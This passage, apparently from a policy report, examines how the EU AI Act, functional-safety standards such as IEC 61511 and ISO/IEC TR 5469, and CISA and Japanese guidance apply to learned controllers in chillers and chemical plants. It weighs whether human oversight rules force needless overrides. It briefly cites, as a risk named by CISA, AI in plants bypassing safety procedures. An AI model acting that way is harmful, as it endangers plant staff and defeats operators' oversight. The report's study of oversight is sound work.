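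If a data centre's cooling controller fails, the servers will probably overheat and service will be lost, but this wouldn't normally endanger people. The draft also counts district cooling as part of the supply of heating. The university plant in Luo and colleagues' trials cooled several buildings, but a similar plant in Europe would be covered only if its operator had critical status and the controller were a safety component.

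Annex III does not list chemical production. The draft leaves out oil refining but includes natural gas treatment, so if both plants were in the EU, Fadhili would belong to a listed sector and the column at Yokkaichi would not.

A chemical column could still come under the Act through the rules on products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this route covers safety components of products such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. An optimiser can count as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous, as with software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance, the draft's example, where a fault could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

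By the same reasoning, a controller that could burst a column might count. However, it would count only if a realistic failure would create the danger, and relief valves and interlocks should prevent most failures from doing so. It is also unclear whether a controller that the owner adds to a plant's DCS is a component of the pressure vessel.

Chillers may also fall under the EU's machinery rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that, under the Omnibus, machinery no longer has to meet the full set of high-risk rules directly. Further legislation will have to set the AI requirements for machinery.

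### When the duties begin

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. Therefore, no plant controller yet had to comply with Article 14 in October 2026.

A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect municipal water works. The Omnibus does not explain how the exemption applies to a controller that keeps learning. Giving the controller additional valves to control looks like a change of design. Retraining the same network daily on new data looks like ordinary operation, but it can change the controller's behaviour considerably, so the exemption could continue after the evidence that supported the original controller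 no longer applies.

### Control and protection in functional-safety standards

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. IEC 61511 requires the safety instrumented system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a control fault cannot disable it, unless engineers build the control system to the safety standard as well.

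The standards grade protection by how often it fails when the plant needs it. At safety integrity level 2, for instance, it may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the process reaches the limit. The expected frequency of accidents is roughly

$$f=d\times P$$

where $d$ is the number of demands per year and $P$ is the chance that the protection fails on each one. IEC 61511 does not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system causes fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 a year. If the protection fails once in 200 demands, an accident is likely about once in 2,300 years.

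This assumption applies to a learned controller too, however good its record. Four years without a problem at Yokkaichi would not justify weaker protection. An operator's mistake can also create a demand on the protection system. If clumsy overrides doubled how often the process reached its limit, accidents would be twice as frequent with the same protection.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function. The AI may make decisions within the function, stay outside it but still be able to affect it, or be unable to affect it. The report also classifies AI technology by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for some simple models, others need additional methods, and for the rest no adequate methods are known. A large neural network that nobody can fully verify can be acceptable for choosing chiller setpoints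 if it can't interfere with the safety function, but it would be much harder to justify using it as the safety function itself.

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to add them.

### Official guidance on AI in plants

The non-binding guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 applies more widely than the EU's high-risk rules because it covers AI in operational technology generally. The risks CISA names include AI that bypasses safety procedures and models that drift as the process changes. In a chiller plant, a fouled heat exchanger could cause such drift.

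CISA also emphasises human-in-the-loop processes and continuous monitoring. "Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves every action, or only that a person supervises and can step in. Plants that use the phrase in their own rules should specify which they mean, since requiring approval for every action would put a closed-loop controller back into advisory mode.

Japan's economy ministry and two other government bodies issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, with a second edition in 2021. Under the guidelines, the plant's needs determine how accurate the AI's output must be, which in turn determines the required quality of the data and model. For example, if a column's liquid level must stay in range, that requirement determines how large an error the controller can make and which weather its training data must include. The guidelines focus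 on evidence that the AI is reliable, not on approval of individual actions.

### Whether the rules force harmful interventions

None of these texts clearly requires an operator to interrupt a learned controller that is working well. Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, and the functional-safety standards require equipment that acts automatically when the process reaches a limit. A plant can meet both requirements without anyone reviewing each setpoint.

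The chiller controller described earlier issued a set of twelve settings every five minutes, or 288 sets a day. An operator who had to approve every set, at one minute each, would spend 4.8 hours a day on it, and a minute is too short to compare even a few of the alternatives. A company might still decide for itself to require this, because signed approvals are easy to show an inspector.

The procedures for limiting harm from overrides seem compatible with Article 14, as long as the emergency stop still works immediately. A rule that made operators justify a stop before it took effect would be much harder to defend.

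The provision on automation bias in Article 14 could lead to more needless overrides, because it requires awareness of relying too much on a system but does not mention relying too little. Training that only warned operators about over-reliance could make them more distrustful. As in the earlier example, a more distrustful operator stops more wrong decisions but also far more good ones. The duty to help operators understand the system's abilities and limitations counters this effect, since operators who know how a good controller behaves have less reason to stop it for an unfamiliar move.

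### Oversight in name only

Some critics doubt that a legal right to intervene makes anyone safer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one who complains that many people treat human oversight as a "panacea", although the overseers may not understand how a system reached its result. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, claims there is no evidence that such oversight works. That claim is too broad, because the merchants in the car-parts experiment improved some automated decisions. But they had useful knowledge that the software lacked, and a law cannot ensure that a plant operator will have such knowledge.

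Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on providers, although the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. They add that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is difficult to enforce. An operator who knows about automation bias can still miss a fault while watching six units alone at night, and the company running the plant decides how many people are on shift.

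According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a vendor's guide, Article 26(2) of the Act does require that company to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters at a plant like Yokkaichi, where operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the controller. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a stop button should not be enough if nobody knows when to press it. But the article does not specify how much time an overseer needs or how many systems one person may watch.

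Before the Omnibus, companies had to ensure that staff using any AI system knew enough about it. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies. The separate requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain. But most of the controllers described here would probably not be high-risk, so the weaker duty would apply to their operators.

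The European Commission is also preparing guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The Commission could make the oversight duty easier to enforce by using the guidelines to ask for evidence that oversight works. A plant could submit its operators' results from the simulator test described earlier, run with the same staffing and time pressure as on a normal shift. These results would be better evidence of how well the operators oversee the controller than a training certificate or a log of approvals.
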